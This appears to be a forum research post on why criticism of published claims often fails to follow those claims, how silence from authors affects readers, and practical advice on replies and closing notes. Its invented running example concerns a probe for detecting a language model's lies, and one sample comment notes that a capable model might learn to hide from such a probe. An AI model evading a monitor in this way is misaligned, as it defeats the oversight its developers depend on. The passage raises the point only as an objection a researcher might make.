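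If specialists mention a criticism 15% of the time and the people who rely on their papers pass it on at the same rate, it reaches only about 2% of papers at the second step (0.15 × 0.15). This assumes that nobody at the second step goes back to the original article, so the real figure may be higher.

The overall result warrants some caution. The researchers classed only 65% of a sample of letters in *PNAS* as valid criticism, and the rest would dilute any effect in that journal. In three of the journals, papers that received a letter in their year of publication also tended to gain fewer citations than expected. That may be noise, but it would be worth checking on a forum, where objections can arrive within hours.

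Economics shows much the same pattern. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined replications published as comments in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. Other authors barely cited the comments, and even those that found substantive problems did not affect citations of the original papers. In the paper's survey, the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the original contribution had survived. Steady citations would be less worrying where the original authors were right.

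#### Why criticized papers are cited more

Formal criticism can even look like an advantage. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) compared papers that had drawn formal comments with other papers from the same year in 13 journals. The commented papers had more citations on average and appeared among the most cited 5% more often than chance would predict. In *Physical Review D*, for example, 15% of the commented papers were in the top 5%.

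Criticism doesn't necessarily make a paper successful. Radicchi couldn't compare citations before and after the comments because they usually came out too soon after the papers, on average 8.2 months later in *Science*. He thought scientists probably recognise important papers early and examine them more closely, but that a dispute could also attract attention. The larger study supports the first explanation, because criticised papers had little advantage over others that were already equally well cited.

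#### What a citation doesn't show

A citation may have nothing to do with the disputed claim. In *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, Branch (2013) examined 664 papers that cited the article projecting that fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% referred to the projection. Most of the others could have kept citing the article even if everyone had stopped believing the projection.

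In news coverage, however, the old claim was still circulating in 2010, when a report announced that people would eat fish stocks "to extinction by 2050", according to a passage from Banobi and colleagues that The Scholarly Kitchen quotes. By then, the original article's lead author had published a new paper with many of his critics. They reversed the projection and expected stocks to rebuild in five of ten well-studied ecosystems.

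Citation counts also miss people who stop citing a paper. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article said that people in his field ignore a discredited paper, so they have no reason to cite the rebuttal either.

None of these studies isolates the effect of silence. Journals often print the author's reply beside a comment, so many of these critiques had an answer. The studies show that criticism often fails to follow the claim it addresses, but not whether a reply from the author makes that more or less likely. Critics may also be better off on forums than in journals. Other commenters on The Scholarly Kitchen's article wanted journals to display rebuttals alongside the original paper. LessWrong already does this when the critique is a comment, so anyone who follows a link to the post can scroll down to the objection.

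### How a critique gains standing it hasn't earned

If onlookers take silence for defeat, an unanswered critique gains standing and the claim loses it, even if the critique is wrong. Sabien connects this with Brandolini's law, the observation that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. In his hypothetical example, someone spends ten seconds on a bad challenge, and the author must then spend ten minutes refuting it or lose 10% of her credibility with onlookers. Either outcome favors the critic.

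The problem is worst with authors who rarely reply. The first author in the previous section's table leaves 93% of unsound critiques unanswered. As these accumulate over several years, a newcomer may take the long list as a sign that her work is seriously flawed. An equally careful author who answers most critics would have a much shorter list of unanswered critiques.

Yudkowsky corrected Pope on self-improvement in two sentences. If he had not replied, Pope's post would probably still contain an objection to a claim Yudkowsky says he never made. Readers could reasonably have thought that objection one of the strongest, because Pope had been most confident in it.

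A critique can also gain standing as people repeat it, even if nobody lies or adds evidence. One writer says that nobody has answered an objection, the next says that nobody can answer it, and a third calls the original claim refuted. Something similar happened to Pope's post on evolution, which critiqued other people's arguments. When Belrose called the evolution analogy "now-debunked", she gave Pope's critique more standing than the discussion under his post supported, and she gave the analogy less.

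Even when an author answers a critique, someone who has heard about the objection may never hear about the reply. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* reports that authors' replies get even fewer citations and less attention than the letters they answer. On a forum, readers are more likely to miss the reply if the critique is a separate post and the author answers only under the original post.

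Standing attracts scrutiny, which limits the damage. The journals' critical letters were concentrated on highly cited papers, and two people wrote full replies to Pope's post because it had won a prize. A flawed critique will probably be criticized in turn if it is prominent, but probably not if it is an obscure comment that a few people remember as decisive.

### How to test both effects on the forums

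Nobody seems to have measured either effect on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Apart from the experiment with politicians, the evidence for the first effect is anecdote and guesswork. Studies have measured the second effect in journals, but the evidence for it on the forums consists of individual cases like Belrose's citation.

It would be easier to start with links. A team could choose posts that each drew a substantive critique in the comments, some answered by the author and some not, and use pingbacks to find later posts that link to them. Two people who don't know whether the original author replied would then read each linking passage and record whether it relies on the disputed claim, whether it mentions the objection, and whether it treats the claim as settled. Branch's 11% figure is the reason to check whether the passage relies on the claim.

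The two effects predict different results.

| What the team measures | If readers take silence for defeat | If later authors overlook the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Links that rely on the claim, before and after the critique | They become rarer, especially if the author doesn't reply | They stay about as common, whether or not the author replies |
| Links that mention the objection | More common if the author doesn't reply | Rare in both cases |
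| Later posts by people who commented in the thread, compared with posts by others | Commenters become more doubtful about the claim | Others treat the claim as they did before |

When a critique goes unanswered, people who took part in the discussion might trust the claim less while everyone else goes on citing it. The journal data on specialists suggest roughly this pattern.

The sample would have to be fairly large. With p₁ and p₂ for the shares of links that mention the objection in the two groups, the number of links needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

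7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10% of links mention an answered objection and 20% mention an unanswered one, the team would need about 200 links in each group, and more in practice because links to the same post aren't independent.

A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove that silence caused it. Authors may leave sound objections unanswered more often, so a claim could lose standing because the objection was good. The team could address this by asking a random half of the authors with unanswered critiques to reply. But if only 30% of those asked replied, the gap would shrink from 20% versus 10% to 20% versus 17%, and the study would need about 2,600 links in each group. The forums may not have that many.

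An experiment with readers would be more practical for the first effect. Each reader would be randomly assigned to see the same post without the critique, with the critique alone, or with the critique and the author's answer. Readers would rate how likely the claim is, both before and after seeing the comments. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of an unanswered critique, but part of that effect comes from the critique's argument. To separate the argument's effect from that of the silence, a fourth version could say that the comments closed before the author could respond. LessWrong could also use its voting records to check whether karma falls after a good critique, and whether a reply stops the fall.

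Some of the critiques in the experiment should be wrong in a way that a careful reader could find. The team could then see how often an author's silence leads people to believe a bad objection.

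## Getting an objection answered or closed

An author who can't answer an objection can still write a closing note, a short public statement that she accepts it, rejects it, has deferred it or declines to answer. This takes a few minutes and saves readers from guessing what her silence means. Critics can write objections that are easier to answer or close, and moderators can encourage both. The advice below draws on forum users' experience and on the failures in earlier cases, not on controlled trials.

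### What a critic can do

A critic should start by quoting the exact sentence she disputes. Otherwise the author may defend a different claim, or later edit the post and leave the critic objecting to something readers can't find. Quoting doesn't prevent misreading, so it also helps to add a sentence saying what she takes the claim to mean. Pope, for example, was responding to Yudkowsky's own words about self-improvement, and Yudkowsky said Pope still misread them.

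The objection that would change the conclusion should come first. If it comes later, a busy author may answer only the first point, and the thread will look as if he has dealt with the whole comment. Any other serious objection can go in a separate comment, where it gets its own replies and votes.

A critic should also make clear that her comment is an objection. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka describes seminars where someone politely asks how the speaker got from a lemma to a proof. The person asking may be confused or may be pointing out a flaw. He considers this healthy in a seminar, where people can usually tell which it is, but thinks it works badly on a forum. An author who mistakes an objection for a request for clarification will explain the step again without defending it.

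Next, the critic says what answer would satisfy her. This tells the author how much work he faces, and he is less likely to run an experiment that doesn't address her point. It also commits the critic to that standard, since readers will notice if she gets the evidence she asked for and then demands something else.

Finally, she can release the author from replying, if she means it. *Obligated to Respond* suggests three ways to do this:

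- Say that you don't know whether the author will even see the comment.
- Say what you think the author means, and that your objection probably doesn't apply if you have misunderstood.
- Write something like "please feel free to skip over this if it's too time-consuming".

The third most clearly frees the author from replying. The second still invites a very short reply, because the author only has to say whether the critic understood him. Giving an author permission to skip a comment has a drawback for the critic, because readers then learn almost nothing from the author's silence. A critic who thinks the author should answer is better off asking for a one-line note if the author has no time.

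#### An invented comment, rewritten

The comment below responds to the invented post about a probe that detects a language model's lies.

> I have a lot of issues with this post. People have claimed to read models' minds for years and it never works out, so why would this be different? You should also engage with the literature on lying, because "lie" implies intent and I doubt a language model has any. Which layer did you use? I couldn't tell whether the lies were spontaneous, since it looks like you told the model to lie. If you did, what are we even measuring? The graphs are hard to read. And a really capable model would just learn to hide from the probe, so I don't see how this helps with the problem we care about. Has anyone tried it on larger models?

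The fourth point, the objection about prompts, could undermine the 95% result, but the critic phrased it as a puzzled question. The author could reply with the layer number and a promise to fix the graphs, and the reply would look friendly and complete without addressing the objection.

> You conclude that developers could use such probes to catch a deceptive model. I take that to include a model that lies without being told to, and I don't think the experiment supports that. Every lie in your training and test data came from a prompt telling the model to lie, so the probe may have learned to detect that instruction. Testing the probe on lies the model told without an instruction would settle this for me, and so would limiting the conclusion to instructed lies. If you don't have time for either, a line saying so would be enough.

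The author can now answer with a test result, an edit or a one-line reply. The point about models hiding from the probe is also substantive and deserves its own comment. The critic can include the question about the layer in that comment or drop it.

This procedure takes time. The critic has to reread the post, decide which objection matters most and cut some points she enjoyed making. Some critics won't bother, and an untidy comment with a good objection is more useful than no comment. It therefore makes sense to offer these steps as advice, and for authors to answer good objections from critics who don't follow them.

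#### When no answer comes

If the critic gets no answer after a few weeks, she can follow up once, ideally by asking whether the author has answered the objection elsewhere, since he can reply to that with a link. The follow-up may also reach an author who missed the original comment. If he no longer reads the site, an email is more likely to work, and the critic can ask to post his reply in the thread.

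A follow-up also makes continued silence a little more informative. In the earlier example of an active author, a 50% chance that she had seen the critique gave her silence a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If a follow-up raises that chance to 75%, the ratio becomes about 1.6, and a 50% prior that the critique is sound rises to 61% instead of 56%.

Further reminders mostly add pressure. In Habryka's account of threads involving Achmiz, fewer users voted on each successive reply. By about the third level, almost all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users. A critic who keeps arguing at that depth is unlikely to reach many new readers, and the scores there are weak evidence of what users across the site think.

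Asking other readers is more useful. Any researcher with the right data can answer a question like "Has anyone tried a probe like this on lies the model wasn't told to tell?", and their answer may resolve the objection even if the author hasn't replied.

The critic can also turn the comment into a post. One reader did this with a long comment disputing Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. Following another user's formatting advice, the reader quoted at least a dozen of Yudkowsky's numbered claims and put a response under each. Anyone who wants to discuss one claim can find it quickly, but an author with only an hour to spare still has to guess which response the critic considers most important. The critic could have said so at the top of the post.

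A critique published as its own post can reach people who will never open the original thread. The critic should link to the original so that a pingback appears, and also leave a short comment there, since the author may not check pingbacks. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators encourage critics to contact the subject of a critical post before publishing it, so that both sides can appear together. Otherwise, some readers may see the criticism and never return for the reply. But contacting the subject first delays the critic and may put some people off writing at all. Some users there would also rather resolve misunderstandings in public, because other readers may share them.

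### What an author can do

An author can wait before replying to comments. *You don't have to respond to every comment* mentions someone who agreed to pay their partner a fine for responding to any comment on their forum post within the first week. Waiting gives other readers time to answer and lets the author see which comments raise the same objection. But early readers see the objections without a reply, which matters most if many people read the post in its first few days.

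The author then asks whether each comment would change her conclusion if it were right, and how long it would take to answer. To answer the first question, she can complete the sentence "if this objection holds, then the claim..." before deciding whether she agrees. This makes it harder to dismiss an objection as minor just because it is annoying.

| | Quick to answer | Slow to answer |
|---|---|---|
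| Would change the conclusion | Answer it first | Answer it if possible; otherwise defer it and narrow the claim |
| Would not change the conclusion | Answer in a line if there is time left | Decline |

The order of replies matters because an author who starts with the easy comments may run out of time before reaching the important ones. It would then look to readers as if she had avoided them.

#### Closing notes

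The sample notes below are all invented replies to comments on the probe post.

| Note | Sample wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | "You're right. I chose the layer after seeing the test results, so 95% is probably too high. I've put a correction at the top and will rerun the test on new questions." | Later readers citing a figure that the author no longer defends |
| Rejected | "I don't think the probe is detecting length. I matched the lengths of true and false answers, as the third paragraph of the methods explains. I'd reconsider if it failed on one-word answers." | A bare denial that gives the critic nothing to check |
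| Deferred | "A model might well learn to hide from the probe. I hope to test this by 1 March. Until then I've limited the conclusion to models that haven't been trained against it. If you see no update by then, assume I haven't done it." | An open promise that readers mistake for an answer |
| Declined | "I'm not going to get into whether models can really lie. It would take an essay, and my results only need the answers to be false. I'm not saying you're wrong, and others are welcome to take it up." | The critic waiting for an answer, and readers assuming the author is stuck |

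An accepted objection is only useful if the post changes too. A good example is an Effective Altruism Forum post by Hauke Hillebrandt, which Lizka calls a classic. Hillebrandt originally claimed in the title that climate change interventions were generally more effective than global development interventions. After a discussion in the comments, he reversed the title and marked it "[updated]", so even people who see only the title get the corrected claim.

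Deferred notes carry the most risk. In the first data-sharing study, 12 authors promised their data and still hadn't sent it six years later. With a date, critics know when it is reasonable to ask again, and the narrower conclusion protects readers if the author never runs the test.

A declined note can be much shorter than the sample. Lizka suggests linking to *You don't have to respond to every comment* and writing, "Thank you for your comment. I appreciate it, but will not engage further." The critic then knows not to wait, but readers can't tell whether the author thinks the objection is wrong, irrelevant or too much work. In the discussion there, Owen gave examples of more informative short replies, such as saying that the author wants to think more about the point, or that the author has never found this kind of argument compelling but can't say exactly why. From the second reply, readers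 learn that the author has no counterargument ready.

Authors can also use closing notes to avoid hard questions, by rejecting every difficult objection in one sentence or declining them all for lack of time. A rejection counts as an answer only if it addresses the step that the critic attacked. A declined objection remains unresolved, and someone citing the post should still mention it.

People who never open the thread won't see notes under individual comments, so the author can also list the main open objections, with links, at the end of the post. This takes a few minutes and makes the claim look less secure, so some authors will be reluctant. But a later writer who checks the post before citing it could then see the objections.

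#### Twelve comments in about two hours

Suppose the probe post receives twelve comments that each took ten minutes to write. By Habryka's five-to-one guess, answering them all in full would take ten hours. The table shows the same comments with sorting and closing notes. The other timings are also guesses.

| Comments | What the author does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | Reads and sorts them, two minutes each | 24 |
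| Three about the prompts | Writes one full answer and links to it twice | 52 |
| One about how she chose the layer | Accepts it and corrects the post | 20 |
| One about the length of the answers | Rejects it, with a reason | 4 |
| One about models hiding from the probe | Defers it and narrows the conclusion | 4 |
| Two about the meaning of "lie" | Declines both | 8 |
| Two requests for clarification | Replies in a sentence or two | 6 |
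| One thank-you and one insult | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | | 118 |

Ten of the twelve commenters get a reply, and the author spends just under two hours. The saving depends partly on whether the three comments about prompts raise the same objection. If they needed separate answers, the total would be 216 minutes, or about three and a half hours. The estimate also leaves out later rounds, which a rejected note in particular may start. The author can say in the note that she doesn't plan to reply again.

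The rerun she promised isn't in the total either. Sorting comments makes correspondence cheaper, but it can't make an experiment cheaper.

### Promising replies in advance

Authors can also tell commenters what replies to expect before anyone writes an objection. *For Better Commenting, Take an Oath of Reply* (DirectedEvolution, 2021) argued that people who don't expect a response may not bother to comment, and proposed ending a post or comment with a realistic promise to reply. An author might offer a particular commenter a few more exchanges, or tell everyone that she will probably respond once but not again unless a comment is exceptionally interesting.

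Oaths are voluntary, and nobody may complain about an author who hasn't made one. An oath expires after three months unless the author renews it. The author may modify or break it because of rudeness or a change in their life, but must announce the change. DirectedEvolution considers only an unannounced failure a real breach, because an oath is meant to give commenters accurate expectations.

DirectedEvolution's own oath was to respond at least once to each top-level comment until the end of August 2021. The oath seems to have had some effect, since DirectedEvolution wrote eight of the thread's 17 comments. But a thread that small doesn't show whether oaths lead people to write more or better comments.

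Vladimir Nesov wrote that a reply from someone with nothing interesting or necessary to say is noise. The user gjm thought even such a reply could be useful, because it shows that the author paid attention. gjm's example was a reply saying that the author won't continue the discussion because the commenter has misunderstood the post too fundamentally. The reply would be more useful if it identified the misunderstanding, which might take one more sentence.

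Another commenter worried that a promise to answer everyone would attract trolls. Others suggested excluding trolls or promising to answer only the first five questions about the piece. Some limit seems necessary. Pope's post got 230 comments, and writing a four-minute note on each would take more than 15 hours.

The user philh liked the idea but thought calling it an "oath" weakened the word, and preferred "reply policy". He also doubted that everyone would understand the unwritten exceptions for rudeness and changed circumstances. DirectedEvolution found "policy" too detached and wanted a warmer word. The exceptions matter more than the name, and an author can write them out in one line.

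The main weakness of a promise to reply is that an author could keep it by thanking every critic without answering their objections. A more useful promise would be, "I'll leave a closing note on any objection to the main conclusion that arrives by 30 November." It covers fewer comments and tells critics what sort of reply to expect. The burden falls on the author, including some embarrassment if she breaks the promise.

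A standing policy takes less effort, because an author can write it once and link to it from every post. It can be as short as a statement that she intends to read all comments but may not answer them, as a commenter under Lizka's post suggested. Another user found this less pointed than replying to someone just to say that no reply is coming. The disadvantage falls mostly on the critic, who may learn from the policy that her work will get no response, but at least she learns this before starting. The link has to appear on each post, because many readers will never see a one-off announcement like TurnTrout's.

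Authors who leave can do something similar by announcing it. Habryka advises anyone who stops using LessWrong to do so "by loudly giving up, not quietly fading", with a comment or a post, because he wants to know when people leave and why. An announcement would also help critics, especially if the author repeats it on their profile and says how to reach them.

### What moderators and editors can do

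#### A written policy on replies

A commenter on Habryka's announcement of the ban suggested that LessWrong publish a policy saying authors don't have to respond to comments. If somebody then claimed that an author's silence showed ignorance, anyone could link to the policy, and moderators could act on the claim. The commenter also wanted the policy to discourage people from trying to win arguments by attrition. On this view, a broadly popular policy would itself establish the norm, so the site wouldn't need to find out what its users already believe about replies.

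Habryka expected much less from this. He wrote in the announcement that even a dedicated post or an addition to the guidelines for new users would "do little to change what is going on". Most authors would never read it, and critics could keep implying that authors owed them a reply without saying so. The commenter has an answer to the first point, since a link can show the policy to people who haven't read it. The second is harder because moderators would still have to decide what a comment implies.

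Journals offer a rough comparison. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) says its member journals must allow debate after publication. Hardwicke and colleagues found that 83 of the 237 members in their sample (35%) had no option for submitting a critique, compared with 40 of the 93 non-members (43%). That is a small difference for a mandatory rule, though some members may have been relying on PubPeer, which COPE's guidance permits, and journals that join COPE may differ from others in other ways.

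A policy would take a few hours to write but could take far longer to enforce. Habryka estimates that he spent around 100 hours almost every year trying to get one user to comment in a way he thought good for the site. *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, about the conflict between Achmiz and Sabien, reports that the LessWrong team had spent hundreds of person-hours over the years working out how to moderate them. That post drew 560 comments. Those disputes were about more than replies, but a rule against implying an obligation to reply could easily lead to more such disputes.

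The policy would probably be most useful as something to link to. It could say that authors may leave comments unanswered, that closing notes are welcome, and that readers may still judge a claim by how well it holds up against objections.

#### Bringing back neglected objections

LessWrong users revisit some old posts in the site's annual review, but objections could resurface much sooner. The list of neglected Alignment Forum posts described earlier led at least one reader to read and comment on a post. Someone could compile a similar list of objections each month, including only those that have a reasonable amount of karma, have gone unanswered for a month and clearly bear on the post's conclusion.

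The compiler would have to search for existing answers and should write to each author before publishing the list. Otherwise the compiler will accuse some authors of ignoring objections they have already answered elsewhere. If each objection took an hour, a list of 20 would take half a working week every month. Being listed would also put public pressure on authors. Leaving out an objection once its author has written a note explaining why they won't answer it would reduce that pressure and give authors a good reason to write the note.

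LessWrong already shows popular comments in a section of its front page, so a strong critique can become more prominent than the post it criticises. This requires no extra work, but it does little for an objection that few people have noticed. One user worried that the section encourages people to read the comments before the post and to take sides.

#### Inviting or requiring a reply

Journal editors, unlike forum moderators, can ask for a reply before they print a critique. Slavov (2015), in *Making the most of peer review*, wanted journals to be responsible for criticism on certain outside websites too. They would have to publish the authors' response to every substantive concern that a named commenter raised there within a set period. Slavov listed which concerns would require a response.

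| Authors would have to respond to | Authors would not have to respond to |
|---|---|
| Crucial controls that are missing | Requests for data or experiments that go beyond the paper's scope |
| Major inconsistencies between the data and the main conclusions | Doubts about novelty or significance |
| Conflicts with earlier research that the paper doesn't discuss | Questions that the peer reviewers raised and settled |
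| Readers' failure to reproduce the paper's analyses | |
| Errors in mathematical proofs | |

Forum authors could use most of this list to sort the comments they receive. The objection about prompts, for example, is about a missing control, while a request to try larger models may go beyond the post's scope. The last exemption rarely applies because most forum posts have not been peer reviewed.

Slavov supports the proposal with cases where online criticism was fast and important. In January 2014, *Nature* published two papers on a supposedly simple way to produce stem cells. Readers immediately raised concerns on PubPeer and blogs, and both papers had been retracted by July. In December 2010, *Science* published a paper claiming that a bacterium's DNA contained arsenic in place of phosphorus. Critics were soon blogging about it, and the journal printed eight formal comments the following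 May. These cases are good evidence that editors should read online criticism, but not that compulsory replies work, because the journals acted without Slavov's rule.

The proposed deadline, possibly as short as a few weeks or a month, would also exclude much valid criticism. In the study of comments on PLOS articles, only about half arrived in the first four weeks. Hardwicke and colleagues argue that time limits on critiques have no scientific justification, because somebody may find an important flaw at any time. But without a limit, authors would have to keep replying indefinitely. A journal could compromise by accepting critiques at any time and requiring replies only for the first year or two.

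Requiring a reply may also achieve little. Some journals already print an author's reply with nearly every letter, but nearly all the replies in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample stood by the original claims, and the *COMPare* team found problems in nearly all the replies to its letters. An editor who requires a reply should also check whether it addresses the objection, and return it if it doesn't. This takes editorial time and may annoy authors.

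Forums have even less leverage. LessWrong could hardly withhold a post until its author answered comments, since comments come after publication, and an unpaid author who dislikes a reply requirement can publish elsewhere. Inviting authors to reply seems more suitable than requiring it. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that journals hire an independent editor for critiques and promote the most informative web comments to formal letters. On a smaller scale, a forum could have someone choose a few important objections each month and ask the authors for closing notes. The person who compiles the list of neglected objections could do this, since the search would be the same.

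#### Automated flagging

A language model could do part of that search by reading threads and flagging substantive objections with no apparent answer. The study of Reddit and Moltbook described earlier gives one reason to check those flags carefully. The two language models that judged whether a challenge had led to a substantive repair must have disagreed about at least 126 of the 500 challenges. That study wasn't about alignment posts, and a different model or clearer instructions might do better, but a site's list of unanswered objections could depend heavily on which model it used.

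If few comments are unanswered critiques, even a fairly accurate tool for finding them would produce many false flags. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are unanswered critiques, and the tool catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, would be right. The hand-rated sample proposed earlier for measuring reply rates could provide real figures by showing how many unanswered critiques a tool finds and how many of its flags are wrong.

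The site would pay for the computing, but mistakes would mostly hurt authors. A public "unanswered" label would hurt an author who had replied in another post, and she would have to spend time getting it removed. It would be safer to send flags privately, either to the author as a reminder or to an editor who checks them first. An author who gets a private flag by mistake can ignore it, and one who had missed the objection can still answer it.
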